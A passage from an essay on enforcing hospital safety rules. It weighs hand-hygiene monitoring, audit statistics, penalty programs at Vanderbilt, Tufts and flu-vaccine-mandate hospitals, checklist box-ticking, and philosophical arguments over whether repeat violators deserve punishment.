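Some units later stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often staff used the dispensers. In those units, use fell to 28.4 times a day per bed, compared with 35 before the study. Staats and colleagues interpret this as "crowding out," in which an outside reason for doing something displaces a person's own reason. On this account, caregivers first cleaned their hands for their patients' sake, then partly because the badges let managers see the results, and had neither reason once the badges were gone. Dai said the outside pressure included fear of punishment, but acknowledged in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the researchers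 had no data on the underlying psychology.

RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) suggests another explanation: staff may have concluded that management no longer cared. It also reports that units typically gave up the badges after about a year, when the budget ran out. A hospital short of money may also have cut staff or training, and the researchers had no information about management policies.

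The size of the fall is also uncertain. A drop from 35 uses a day to 28.4 is nearly a fifth, but RFID Journal reports that compliance fell from about 46% to 44%. It also reports that 12 units stopped tracking, while a conference abstract by Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) reports nine. Either way, the gains disappeared when tracking stopped, so a hospital that wants to monitor individuals should budget to do so indefinitely.

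A hospital might not have to monitor hand hygiene continuously. The Becker's ASC Review article *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene?* summarizes a study of a Toronto rehabilitation unit that switched on its monitors three times, at six-month intervals. Use of the hand hygiene dispensers declined during continuous monitoring and recovered when a new round began.

Staats's study used nGage badges, which Levin and colleagues say are the model that Pineles found so unreliable on real wards. This does little to weaken the main findings, because the researchers could count dispenser use across a whole unit without knowing who had pressed the lever. Unreliable badges would matter a great deal, though, if a nurse's suspension depended on her own score.

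### A worked example

Even a perfectly accurate observer can accuse the wrong people if he doesn't watch them for long enough. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clinicians, of whom 950 clean their hands 90% of the time and 50 do so 60% of the time. Auditors observe each person ten times and flag anyone with three or more misses.

Suppose a hospital has 950 clinicians who follow a safety rule 90% of the time and 50 who follow it 60% of the time. Auditors observe each clinician ten times and flag anyone who misses three or more times. A clinician in the larger group will usually miss at most once, but has about a 7% chance of being flagged. For a clinician in the smaller group, the chance is about 83%. The auditors therefore flag about 67 people from the larger group and 42 from the smaller one. Only 38% of the people flagged are the ones the hospital was looking for, because the compliant group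 is so large that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose the hospital acts only if the same person is flagged again in a second period. About 35 of the 50 persistent violators and 5 of the other 950 clinicians would meet that test. Persistent violators would then make up 88% of those flagged twice, but 15 of them would escape. Taking more observations works better than requiring a second flag. If auditors watched everyone 30 times and flagged those with eight or more misses, they would catch 48 of the 50 and only 7 of the others.

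| Rule | Flagged among the 950 | Flagged among the 50 | Intended targets as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more misses in 10 observations | 67 | 42 | 38% |
| The same result in two separate periods | 5 | 35 | 88% |
| Eight or more misses in 30 observations | 7 | 48 | 87% |

These figures assume that observations are independent, meaning that missing one cleaning makes a clinician no more likely to miss the next. Real observations come in clusters. An auditor may see a nurse ten times in one busy hour, or watch her enter and leave five rooms with her arms full. If she cleans her hands both on entering and on leaving each room, or misses both, the ten observations contain only five separate pieces of information. The first rule would then flag 77 of the 950 and 33 of the 50, so only 30% of those flagged would be intended targets.

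A second period doesn't help if the same obstacle remains. Suppose 50 of the 950 work on a ward so badly equipped that anyone there would comply only 60% of the time. They are as likely as the real violators to be flagged twice, so the share of clinicians flagged twice who are real violators drops from 88% to less than half. The hospital would need the substitution test to tell the two groups apart.

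The example also overstates how often most clinicians clean their hands. Steiny Wellsjo (2021), in *Simple Actions, Complex Habits*, analyzed badge data on 13,606 hospital workers and 123 million occasions for hand hygiene. Average compliance was 58%, and only 2% of workers scored above 90%. Someone with the average rate would have about an 86% chance of missing three or more of ten occasions, so the first rule would flag most of the hospital's workers. Steiny Wellsjo thinks few people scored above 90% partly because of badge errors and partly because staff sometimes have their hands full.

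The same data are the best support for the claim that hospitals can identify persistent violators. Steiny Wellsjo found a correlation of 0.84 between workers' compliance in the first and second halves of their records, so people who did badly early on mostly did badly later. With 58 occasions for hand hygiene in a typical shift, a few weeks of badge data would make bad luck an unlikely explanation for a low score. But a faulty badge, or a job that involves carrying things into rooms all day, can also lower a person's score month after month.

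### What "persistent" should mean

A fair policy has to specify how many observations the hospital needs, and ten are too few. For hand hygiene, a reasonable minimum would be thirty in each of two periods, on different days and at different hours, with more if the misses are clustered. To be sanctioned, a clinician should have a compliance rate that is both well below that of colleagues doing the same work and below a fixed percentage. Without the fixed percentage, the hospital could suspend someone undeservedly for ranking last on a ward where everyone complies at least 85% of the time.

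The warning should come between the two periods, so that the second shows what the clinician did after receiving it. Improvement in the second period doesn't prove that the warning worked. In the worked example, 62 of the 67 compliant clinicians flagged in the first period would pass the second without changing anything, so a hospital that had warned all 67 might wrongly think it had reformed 62 of them.

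Clinicians also need enough detail to explain their scores. A nurse who is told only that she scored 54% in March can't dispute it, but if she sees the times and rooms, she may be able to show that she was using a dispenser without a sensor, or that half of the misses came from one emergency. If the evidence comes from a badge, a human observer should confirm it before anyone loses pay. Some violators will follow the rule more often while they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect), but letting a few of them off is better than suspending a nurse because of a faulty badge.

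Treating doctors and nurses equally is hard because auditing tends to catch whoever is easiest to watch. In the Manila hospital's intensive care unit, every nurse wore her own badge, and a television monitor displayed individual results. Visiting clinicians, including consultants, shared group badges, so the hospital couldn't monitor them individually. Penalties based on this monitoring would have recreated the double standard that Wachter complained about, even if the rule formally applied to everyone.

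If a hospital counted how often clinicians broke a rule but not how often they had occasion to follow it, sanctions would fall mainly on nurses, who are at the bedside all day. The hospital should judge doctors and nurses on the same number of observations, even if collecting them takes one shift for a nurse and two months for a consultant who rarely visits the ward. It can't fairly suspend nurses if it can't collect enough observations of consultants.

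## What penalties do to compliance and to reporting

A hospital that has fairly identified its persistent violators still has to decide whether suspending them would make patients safer. Wachter and Pronovost predicted that it would, but had no hospital results to support this. Several hospitals, some before 2009, have tied money, reputation or jobs to following a safety rule, and compliance rose. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the threat of a penalty, and whether penalties make staff less open about what goes wrong.

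### How a penalty might work

A penalty could deter violations. A doctor who would lose a week's pay for neglecting hand hygiene has a new reason to clean his hands. The strength of that reason depends on both the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty, so a heavy penalty that nobody expects to receive may deter less than a light one that is nearly certain.

A penalty also sends a message to people who never receive one. Marx expected employees to test whether management was serious about the time-out. Suspending a senior surgeon would show the other surgeons that it was.

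Suspension also removes the offender for a while, but this would achieve little for hand hygiene. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 clinicians, the 50 who comply 60% of the time account for only 17% of all missed cleanings, because the other 950 each miss one in ten. Replacing all 50 with clinicians as compliant as the rest would raise the hospital's overall compliance from 88.5% to 90%. Removal matters more for the time-out, because if nine surgeons always pause and a tenth never does, the tenth accounts for every omission.

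Penalties also give clinicians reasons to hide violations and errors. A doctor can clean his hands only when an auditor is in sight. A nurse who gave the wrong drug after skipping the barcode scan has to admit the skipped scan if she reports the error honestly, so a penalty for skipping scans may deter her from reporting it. A surgical team can tick every box on a form after a pause in which nobody listened. If Staats and colleagues are right about crowding out, outside pressure may also weaken a clinician's own reasons for following the rule.

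### Vanderbilt's hand hygiene program

*Sustained Improvement in Hand Hygiene Adherence* (Talbot, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) describes a program at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville that combined several kinds of pressure, with discipline as the last resort. From 2004 the medical center had trained its staff every year, held awareness events and observed some hand cleanings, with limited effect. In the summer of 2009 it made hand hygiene an institutional goal and tied its leaders' performance reviews and incentive pay to the results. Each clinical area lent an observer to watch staff in another area, where the observer had no authority over anyone. Observers recorded whether people cleaned their hands on entering and leaving a patient's surroundings.

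The program also had a small financial incentive. Vanderbilt insures itself against malpractice claims, and its departments and facilities pay annual premiums into a trust. They could earn back up to 2.5% of their premiums by meeting the hand hygiene goals. For a doctor with a $10,000 premium, that came to at most $250, which the department's leaders could spend as they chose. The medical center never reached its highest goal, so departments received three-quarters of the available money in the first year and half in each of the next two.

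The rebate depended on compliance across the whole medical center, so no doctor could noticeably change it by cleaning his own hands. It is very unlikely to have deterred individual doctors, but it may have worked as a signal to department heads, who also had a reason to care about one another's results.

In November 2010 the medical center added a series of escalating steps:

1. An observer who saw someone miss a cleaning had a "cup of coffee" conversation with them, a respectful and non-judgmental word about that one occasion, whatever the person's rank.
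2. If a whole unit had low compliance, a committee of senior doctors and nurses sent its leaders a confidential letter with a scorecard comparing it with other units. The committee then met them informally to discuss any obstacles.
3. If the unit's leaders could not or would not bring about a change, the committee notified the department chair or hospital director and held a formal meeting.
4. A unit that still resisted had to adopt a corrective plan with deadlines, named people responsible for it, and consequences for failure.

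Vanderbilt called the fourth step disciplinary, but it applied to units. The medical center's separate conduct policy covered individuals who responded unprofessionally to a reminder.

| Period | What was new | Observations | Mean compliance | Mean on inpatient wards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to May 2009 | Nothing (baseline) | 3,032 | 52% | 52% |
| June 2009 to October 2010 | Goals for leaders, rebate, wider observation, posters | 29,351 | 75% | 67% |
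| November 2010 to August 2012 | Conversations, letters to units, escalation | 80,637 | 89% | 87% |

Compliance stayed above 85% from January 2011 until the study ended. The 109,988 observations from the two later periods are enough to show that recorded compliance rose, but not how much of the rise was due to penalties, because Vanderbilt changed many things at once and had no comparison group.

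The baseline also rests on few observations, about 105 a month at a medical center that admits more than 65,000 patients a year, and all of them come from inpatient wards. Outpatient clinics had higher compliance, so adding them in 2009 made the overall improvement look larger. On the wards alone, compliance rose by 15 percentage points before the escalating steps began and by another 20 afterward.

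Even those 20 points may have had little to do with discipline. In the month the escalating steps began, observers started speaking to people who missed a cleaning, which revealed who the observers were. Talbot and colleagues accept that true compliance may have been lower than they recorded, and say the medical center's leaders thought direct feedback was worth that risk. In the German intensive care unit described earlier, a visible observer raised compliance from about 50% to 70%, a gain as large as Vanderbilt's in this period.

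Talbot and colleagues write that "several physicians and nurses" received interventions under the program and the conduct policy, always with the leadership's full support. They don't report how many people or units reached the disciplinary stage, or what happened to them. If only a few did, discipline can have raised compliance mainly as a threat. The program is therefore better evidence for graded accountability with discipline in reserve than for suspending people.

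Talbot and colleagues also looked at infections from catheters and ventilators, which were less common in months when compliance was higher. Compliance and infection rates had both been improving over time, and the medical center was running other infection programs, so they don't claim that hand hygiene caused the decline. Infections fell little until compliance passed about 75%. If that threshold is real, a hospital at 50% would have to improve a lot before its patients saw much benefit.

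### Public rankings at Tufts

Tufts Medical Center in Boston achieved a similar rise without formal penalties. *Physician report cards and rankings yield long-lasting hand hygiene compliance exceeding 90%* (Reich, Goodstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a ten-bed surgical intensive care unit where electronic ordering had freed up much of the unit secretary's time. From her desk, she recorded whether doctors used hand gel as they entered and left patients' rooms. She made 14,671 observations of doctors, trainees and physician assistants in nine months, compared with 206 in the previous year.

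Every month the hospital emailed a ranking of the surgical and medical services, from most to least compliant, without naming individuals. Physicians' compliance rose from 65% in the first month to 91% in the ninth. Reich and colleagues credit some of the effect to "passive public humiliation." After the rankings stopped, compliance stayed above 90% in each of the next 24 months.

The gains at Tufts lasted after the rankings stopped, whereas those at the hospitals in Staats's study disappeared when tracking stopped. One possible reason is that Tufts kept measuring compliance, so doctors may have assumed that someone was still watching. The Tufts study also covered only one unit, had no comparison group, and relied on one observer whose accuracy nobody checked.

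The results from Tufts support Bessler's preference for showing doctors their own data, but they are less informative about persistent violators. A service could reach 91% while one of its surgeons ignored the rule entirely, and a ranking won't deter a surgeon who doesn't mind embarrassing his colleagues.

Hospital managers disagree about whether to use penalties. McInnes, Phillips and colleagues interviewed 13 senior managers at a Sydney teaching hospital for *A qualitative study of senior hospital managers' views* (2014). One thought it was overdue "to actually start to use a hammer." Another asked how he could discipline people who took shortcuts because they were running late. All 13 preferred any penalties to increase in steps, from a warning and further education to suspension or dismissal. But one manager said that managers typically avoid confronting poor performance, and staff who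 know this will not take the threat of suspension or dismissal seriously.

### Flu vaccination as a condition of employment

Penalties have had a much clearer effect on flu vaccination. Some American hospitals dismiss employees who refuse the vaccine without an accepted medical or religious reason.

BJC HealthCare, a St. Louis-area hospital system with more than 26,000 employees, introduced its flu vaccination requirement in two stages. According to *Flu-shot mandate nets 98% vaccination rate in Mo. health system* (O'Reilly, 2010), the vaccination rate rose from 54% to 71% in 2007, when employees had to get vaccinated or sign a statement. In 2008 BJC made vaccination a condition of employment, and the rate reached 98%.

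BJC's two stages help separate effects that Vanderbilt's program mixed together. The vaccination rate rose 17 percentage points after BJC required everyone to record a decision, and another 27 after it threatened their jobs. BJC may also have promoted the vaccine harder in those years, but a jump to 98% in a single year would be hard to explain without the mandate.

| Hospital system | Rate without a mandate | Rate with a mandate |
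|---|---|---|
| BJC HealthCare, St. Louis | 54%, then 71% under the vaccinate-or-sign policy | 98% |
| Virginia Mason, Seattle | 36% among US health workers in 2003 | 97.6% in the first year, over 98% in the next four |
| Henry Ford, Detroit | 63% among US health workers | 99% in the first two years |

The national rates are a weaker comparison than BJC's own earlier figures, because a hospital committed enough to vaccination to impose a mandate may already have had an above-average rate. Henry Ford Health System's *Mandatory Policy Boosts Flu Vaccination Rates Among Health Care Workers* (2014) does quote one of the system's physicians as saying the rate improved substantially only after the mandate.

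Virginia Mason was the first to mandate influenza vaccination for its health workers. In *Mandatory Influenza Vaccination of Healthcare Workers*, Rakita, Hagar and colleagues (2010) report that 4,588 of its 4,703 health workers were vaccinated in the first year, and that fewer than 0.2% refused and left. With so few departures, the mandate must have worked almost entirely by changing workers' behavior rather than by removing those who refused.

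The nurses' union at Virginia Mason challenged the hospital's flu shot mandate, and an arbitrator ruled that it broke the union's contract, so the hospital could not fire the 600 or so unionized nurses for refusing. Close to 90% of them got vaccinated anyway, according to *Washington state hospital sees 96% compliance with flu shots* (O'Reilly, 2006). The others had to wear masks around patients. The nurses may have worried that the hospital would win its appeal, but a clear requirement, with some inconvenience for refusing, can probably achieve much of what a threat of dismissal does.

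### Why hand hygiene is harder to enforce

A hospital can identify every employee who refuses the flu vaccine, because it is given once a year and recorded. Missed hand hygiene will almost always go undetected. A nurse who has 58 occasions for hand hygiene in a typical shift, and works 150 shifts a year, has 8,700 a year. If auditors watch her 60 times, they see fewer than 1% of them.

Vaccination also takes only one decision, and the hospital can remind people until they make it. Hand hygiene has to become a habit that staff keep up even when they are distracted or eleven hours into a shift. The threat of a penalty that persuades a nurse to get vaccinated can't do much about the hand cleanings she misses without thinking.

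In addition, a vaccine works equally well whether the employee is willing or resentful. Like vaccination, a surgical time-out is infrequent and has witnesses, but a resentful surgeon can formally comply while making it nearly worthless.

Even for vaccination, the figures measure compliance rather than safety. O'Reilly noted that when Virginia Mason introduced its mandate, it was unclear how much of the spread of flu was due to health workers. A mandate that gets 98% of staff vaccinated has succeeded as a penalty, but its benefit to patients depends on how many would otherwise have caught flu from staff.

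### Box-ticking

Many hospitals judge whether surgical teams use the safety checklist by looking at the teams' own records. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared these records with video and sound recordings of 45 gynecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. Nurses had ticked off 95% of the time-out items on a computer, but the recordings showed that the teams completed 47%.

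Every team held a time-out before the first incision, but half lasted about 40 seconds or less. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so they may have missed some silent checks. But a time-out is meant to let everyone hear the answers. The staff had also agreed to the recording, so they were probably not trying to deceive anyone.

The computerized triggers that Wachter and Pronovost suggested would not have detected a problem in Copenhagen, because every operation had a time-out on record. Watching the videos would not have revealed an obvious candidate for suspension either. The average team left out half the items, so nearly everyone would have escaped sanction under the substitution test.

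Other hospitals have the same problem. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review that included 13 studies of compliance, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations but that completion rates varied widely. In *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle (2026) discuss a Belgian study of 212 operations on blood vessels that also found a gap between recorded and observed time-outs. The study's researchers suspected that the checklist had become a matter of ticking boxes to satisfy administrators. Turley and Brindle add that the person who records compliance usually belongs to the surgical team and may feel pressure to report a good result.

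This research shows that box-ticking is already common, but it doesn't prove that penalties cause it, because the researchers did not compare hospitals with and without penalties. A hospital that suspended surgeons for missing records would give their teams another reason to complete the records, whether or not they had done the checks. This may partly explain Ontario's disappointing results.

Penalties based on direct observation would be harder to evade. If the hospital penalized teams only for skipping the three essential checks of patient, procedure and site, an auditor could tell whether a team had said these aloud, but would have more trouble judging whether anyone was paying attention.

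### Dekker and Hugh's objection

In their 2010 letter, Dekker and Hugh argued that penalties would reduce accountability. They cited a two-year study in "a large facility" and wrote that penalties there had failed to deter undesirable behavior and "drove evidence of noncompliance underground." They said intervention by peers had worked better.

In *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2007), Dekker and Tom Laursen followed an organization that wished to remain anonymous. Laursen was an air traffic controller who had headed incident investigation and introduced a confidential reporting system. The organization employed 1,400 people, 400 of them operators in direct contact with a safety-critical process. Dekker and Laursen don't identify the industry, and nothing in their account suggests a hospital.

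At first, an operator involved in an incident had to report it to his line manager, who usually reminded him to be careful, coached him or sent him for retraining. About six months into the study, the organization let operators report instead to a new safety staff of fellow operators, who kept the names of those who reported confidential. Dekker and Laursen interviewed staff before and after the change and compared the incident reports from the two periods.

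Reports became more numerous and more informative after the change. Under the old system, fear had kept some people quiet, but operators had also been quick to confess to an error or violation, because a brief confession ended the matter before anyone asked harder questions. One operator admitted that he had not told the truth about an incident, with his manager's encouragement. The manager had assumed a single cause, and the operator built his story around it. The organization then reprimanded or retrained him and learned nothing about the conditions that had led to the incident.

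This is good evidence that a punitive system can produce misleading reports. The evidence that penalties "did not deter" is weaker. The number of incidents had not fallen under the old system, but Dekker and Laursen don't show that it fell under the new one either. They point out that serious incidents are too rare in very safe organizations for such counts to be useful. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers worked closely with the new safety staff whose work they were evaluating.

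The interviews also complicate the letter's account of fear. Operators said they became more willing to report mainly because they could now make a difference, rather than because they no longer expected punishment. They liked explaining an incident to a colleague who understood the job. A hospital that abolished all penalties but didn't read its incident reports might therefore gain little.

Dekker and Laursen studied responses to incidents. One memo scolded an operator for letting a single problem distract him, which is an error rather than a violation. Most of the "punitive" responses were reminders, coaching and retraining, which Wachter and Pronovost wanted hospitals to try before imposing any penalty. One trainee did lose his job, also after an incident. The study did not cover people who kept breaking a rule after repeated warnings, so its results can't show whether suspending them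 would work.

### Penalties and incident reporting

Legal threats provide further evidence that fear discourages reporting. Dekker and Laursen cite confidential reporting systems in which reports fell dramatically or stopped after court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had filed them. A hospital that suspends a doctor for neglecting hand hygiene poses a much smaller threat to someone reporting a medication error, but staff may not trust it to keep error reports separate from discipline.

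Many hospitals have tried to reassure staff by adopting a just culture. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 American hospitals, 211 of which had adopted one (Physician's Weekly, 2018), and found no association between just culture and their quality ratings. In 25 hospitals, self-reporting was one of the three main sources of cases for doctors to review, and those hospitals were no more likely than the others to have adopted a just culture. Just over half of staff in a national survey still felt that their mistakes were held against them. Managers rated their hospitals' response to error about 20% more favorably than staff did.

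Edwards's results may show only that adopting a policy is easier than practicing it, and they don't measure the effect of penalties. But they suggest that Wachter and Pronovost's critics were wrong to worry that penalties would damage a no-blame culture, because many hospitals never had one. A hospital can make nurses feel blamed for honest errors while doing nothing about a surgeon who refuses time-outs.

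Comparisons between countries don't show a simple link between blame and under-reporting either. *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* compares the department's survey results with others from Sweden, Germany and the United States. American hospitals scored worst on responding to errors without punishment but best on how often staff reported them. The Swiss department scored well on its response to errors but poorly on reporting, and two-thirds of its respondents had reported nothing in six months. These are unadjusted averages from very different health systems, so they are no reason to think that blame encourages reporting. They are consistent with Dekker and Laursen's finding that staff need more than an absence of fear to report errors.

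Recent research has mostly examined how clinicians feel after an incident, rather than whether they report the next one. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. Supportive, non-punitive responses were generally associated with less distress and better recovery. But no study had followed staff over time to see whether the organization's response changed how often they reported incidents or near misses, or spoke up about danger.

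### Penalties for error and penalties for violation

Both sides have relied on evidence about conduct other than persistent violation. Dekker and Hugh used a study of incidents to oppose penalties for people who ignore repeated warnings. Wachter's "must do" list put flu vaccination beside hand washing, although a threat that works for one may not work for the other.

| Evidence | What staff had done | What could happen to them |
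|---|---|---|
| Dekker and Laursen | Been involved in an incident, often through error | Reprimand, coaching, retraining, occasionally dismissal |
| Edwards | Made errors | Whatever their hospital did, under a just culture or not |
| Vaccination mandates | Refused an explicit requirement | Dismissal |
| Talbot and colleagues | Missed hand cleanings for any reason | A conversation, pressure on their unit, discipline as a last resort |
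| Reich and colleagues | Missed hand cleanings for any reason | A low public ranking for their service |

Vaccination mandates are the closest thing to a test of penalties for violation, because an employee who refuses the vaccine after reminders and a deadline has clearly made a choice. They give good reason to expect that threatening suspension would work on a surgeon who openly refuses time-outs, because he has also made a choice and others see him make it. The threat would probably get him to hold a time-out, though not necessarily a careful one. For hand hygiene, where most omissions go unseen and many are habitual, the evidence is stronger for frequent observation and prompt feedback. Suspending the few clinicians who ignore both may still be worthwhile, but nobody has measured its added effect.

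The risk to incident reporting also depends on the rule. A manager in Sydney told McInnes and colleagues that nobody would fill out an incident form for a missed hand cleaning, because such misses are so common. A hospital that penalized these misses would have few reports to lose. Penalizing skipped barcode scans is riskier, because reports of medication errors are valuable and many would reveal a skipped scan. Likewise, the phlebotomist who mislabelled a tube could not have explained her error without admitting that she had left the bedside.

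A hospital could reduce this risk by basing penalties only on audits and never on what staff disclose in incident reports. Evidence from aviation is somewhat encouraging. The FAA's protection for pilots who report their own breaches has never covered deliberate ones, yet NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation was receiving about 30,000 reports a year when Dekker and Laursen wrote.

Hospitals could also test penalties directly by introducing them in one department after another in random order, as Haugen and colleagues did with the surgical checklist. Overall compliance would be a poor measure of success, because it might barely rise even if every persistent violator reformed. Researchers would need to follow clinicians who had received a warning, compare them with similar clinicians in departments without penalties, and count incident reports in both.

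## Whether repeat violators deserve punishment

A trial could show whether penalties protect patients, but not whether the penalized clinicians deserved them. A hospital might see penalizing a persistent violator as a means to safety, worth doing only if it prevents harm. Or it might think that a clinician who knowingly does wrong deserves to lose something, even if nobody behaves any better afterwards.

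The two justifications usually support the same penalty, but not always. For example, a surgeon might refuse time-outs for years, ignore every warning and then retire before his hospital decides whether to pay him a discretionary bonus. Withholding the bonus would protect none of his patients and, if done quietly, would deter nobody else. A hospital that cared only about safety would therefore pay him, but one that thought he deserved a penalty would have a reason not to.

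The justifications also diverge in less artificial cases:

| Situation | If the aim is safety | If the aim is to give people what they deserve |
|---|---|---|
| A year's suspension would deter surgeons better than two weeks | Choose the year, unless it costs patients too much | Choose two weeks, if the offense merits no more |
| Auditors wrongly flagged a careful nurse, and her suspension has frightened her ward into complying | Possibly let the suspension stand | Reverse it |
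| A trial finds that penalties don't change behavior | Abolish them | Keep them |

Wachter and Pronovost defend punishment on grounds of safety, since their main aim was to save lives. In his post on The Health Care Blog, Wachter made a deterrence argument, quoting Henry Kissinger's remark that "weakness is provocative" and arguing that hospitals had provoked unsafe behavior by failing to act. But he also appealed to fairness when he compared unsigned discharge summaries with unwashed hands and then asked readers, "Does that seem right to you?" The requirement for fair auditing also goes beyond what deterrence needs, since an audit that caught a few careful nurses by mistake could still frighten everyone else into complying.

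Reason came closer to the idea that violators deserve punishment. In a passage that Wachter quotes, he warned that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with the workforce and would "be seen to oppose natural justice." But he was at least partly concerned with what staff would think of management.

### Reis-Dennis's argument

The fullest case for desert comes from the philosopher Reis-Dennis (2018), in *What ‘Just Culture’ doesn't understand about just punishment*. He agrees that hospitals shouldn't punish people for honest errors or for breakdowns they couldn't control. His complaint is that just culture's advocates, among whom he includes Wachter and Pronovost, justify penalties only by their results. His argument runs as follows:

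1. Health care benefits everyone involved only if everyone accepts rules that restrict what they do.
2. A clinician who knowingly breaks these rules without a good excuse takes an unfair advantage of those who follow them.
3. She also expresses contempt for her colleagues and for the patients she puts at risk, by implying that the rules apply to other people and not to her.
4. If she harms a patient, she adds injury to the insult.
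5. Punishment restores everyone's equal standing by taking away something she values, roughly in proportion to the wrong.
6. Punishment does this only if it expresses blame.

A hospital that refuses to blame anyone, or that penalizes people only to deter them, fails to respect its patients, its conscientious staff and even the violator.

Reis-Dennis gives the example of a doctor who leaves an operation she is supervising to take a personal phone call. Her colleagues might like to take their calls too, but they hold back. If the hospital only docked her pay for the minutes she missed, she would be back where she started, without having shown the restraint her colleagues showed. He concludes that she should lose more than she gained.

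The sixth step depends on the difference between a punishment and a price. Suppose a hospital charged surgeons $200 for each missed time-out but didn't criticize them. A wealthy surgeon could pay every week with a clear conscience, and his colleagues would see that he had paid to ignore a rule they still had to follow. By blaming him, the hospital makes clear that paying doesn't entitle him to skip the time-out.

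### Whether deterrence treats people as things

Part of Reis-Dennis's argument is that punishment respects the violator. The idea comes from the philosopher Herbert Morris, who held in 1968 that responsible offenders have a right to punishment because it treats them as persons who chose what they did. A hospital that cares only about behavior has no reason to persuade a surgeon rather than condition him as a trainer conditions a dog. It would also have to endorse brutal penalties if those worked best. Reis-Dennis thinks a wrongdoer might reasonably prefer punishment to being "managed, as one would manage a child, an animal or a machine."

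This is a fair criticism of a hospital that wants compliance at any cost, but it applies less well to Wachter and Pronovost. They would have the hospital explain the evidence for a rule and warn the surgeon before penalizing him. He can consider the evidence and the warning before deciding what to do, which a conditioned animal can't. The suspensions they suggest, of one or two weeks, are also hardly brutal.

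Still, their main justification doesn't rule out excessive punishment. If a trial found that a year's suspension saved more lives than a two-week one, they would have to appeal to what a violator deserves in order to explain why a hospital shouldn't impose the longer suspension.

### A violator who harms nobody

A surgeon might refuse time-outs for ten years without ever operating on the wrong patient or the wrong side. On Reis-Dennis's account, he has caused no injury, but he deserves punishment because he has still taken an unfair advantage and shown contempt. He deserves less punishment than a surgeon whose identical refusals ended with an operation on the wrong knee. Reis-Dennis accepts that the severity of a punishment should depend partly on the consequences, even when the offender couldn't control them.

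Marx's scheme treats the two surgeons alike, and so do Wachter and Pronovost's penalties. There is a case for treating them differently, because the patient with a scar on her healthy knee was harmed in a way that the other surgeon's patients were not. But a hospital would find it hard to let the outcome affect only the size of the penalty. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* lists hindsight bias among the barriers to a just culture, because people judge an action differently depending on how badly it turned out. A panel that knows about the knee may decide that the surgeon was reckless when it would otherwise have called his conduct at-risk. For hand hygiene, the hospital would have to ignore outcomes anyway, because it can rarely tell which missed cleaning caused which infection.

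The unfair advantage is also too small to explain why skipping a time-out is serious. A surgeon who does five operations a week saves perhaps ten minutes. He would save more by missing an hour-long compulsory meeting, and his colleagues would have as much reason to feel that he wasn't doing his share. Skipping the time-out is worse because it exposes a patient to a danger that he could have reduced in a minute or two. The patient's complaint is about that danger. She doesn't conduct time-outs herself, so the surgeon hasn't left her with an unfair share of the work.

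When most people break a rule, it is also unclear whom a violator takes advantage of. If the average clinician cleans her hands 58% of the time, as in the badge data described earlier, a doctor who does so 50% of the time is barely taking advantage of colleagues. The unfairness argument is stronger against one surgeon who refuses time-outs while nine others hold them.

The remaining question is whether repeat violators show contempt. A surgeon who tells his team that time-outs are for people who make mistakes is plainly putting himself above them. A doctor who walks past the hand gel while thinking about the next patient isn't expressing contempt, and Reis-Dennis confines his argument to clear cases of recklessness and malice. If the doctor still hasn't tried to change the habit after several warnings, he is arguably showing that his patients' safety matters little to him. But this is a weaker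 form of disrespect than open refusal, and it deserves a milder response.

In one respect, desert would justify more punishment than Wachter and Pronovost proposed. Reis-Dennis's other example is a nurse who doesn't wash his hands in certain examination rooms because he dislikes the smell of the soap. Reis-Dennis mentions no harm to patients and no earlier warnings, yet treats the nurse's conduct as obvious wrongdoing. For Wachter and Pronovost, counseling or a different soap might be enough. On Reis-Dennis's view, neither would address what the nurse deserved for the months in which he knowingly put patients at risk.

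### Accountability without blame

The ethicist Virginia Sharpe proposed in 2004 that hospitals hold people accountable only for what they do next. As Reis-Dennis describes her view, a hospital practicing "forward-looking accountability" responds to an event by deciding who should take on which duties to prevent another, such as redesigning equipment, reporting problems or investigating causes, rather than who deserves blame. Dekker adopted the idea and dismissed backward-looking accountability as "pretty useless."

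Dekker later developed a restorative version of just culture, which focuses on repairing the damage after an incident. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book on the subject, lists the questions he associates with retribution: which rule someone broke, who did it, what they deserve and who decides. His *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024) instead begins by asking who is hurt, including the patient, the practitioner as a "second victim", the organization and the surrounding community. It then asks whether everyone has explored together what these people need.

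These questions suit a nurse who is distraught after giving the wrong drug. They are less useful for the surgeon with ten years of refusals and no injured patients, because he isn't suffering and has no patient to make amends to. He may also decline to take part. *Restorative initiatives*, a study of such programs in five countries, lists voluntary participation among their principles, and someone who has ignored every warning may well ignore an invitation to talk.

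Under Sharpe and Dekker's approach, the hospital could still bar the surgeon from the operating room to protect patients, without blaming him. The ban would last until he agreed to hold time-outs, which he might do within hours or never. A fixed two-week suspension makes sense as a deterrent or a punishment, but not as protection, since it could end before he changed his mind or continue after he had.

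Reis-Dennis would object that this treats the surgeon as a faulty part and ignores the colleagues who followed the rule. He also argues that a hospital without blame has no place for guilt, apology or forgiveness. That is a good objection to a hospital that only reassigns duties, but restorative justice makes room for apology. Cribb, O'Hara and Waring (2022), in *Improving responses to safety incidents*, describe it as including apologies, agreed remedies and compensation. They also note that some of its advocates think "unjust absolution" can prevent repair as much as unjust retribution can. A patient may not want to reconcile with a surgeon if nobody will say the surgeon was at fault.

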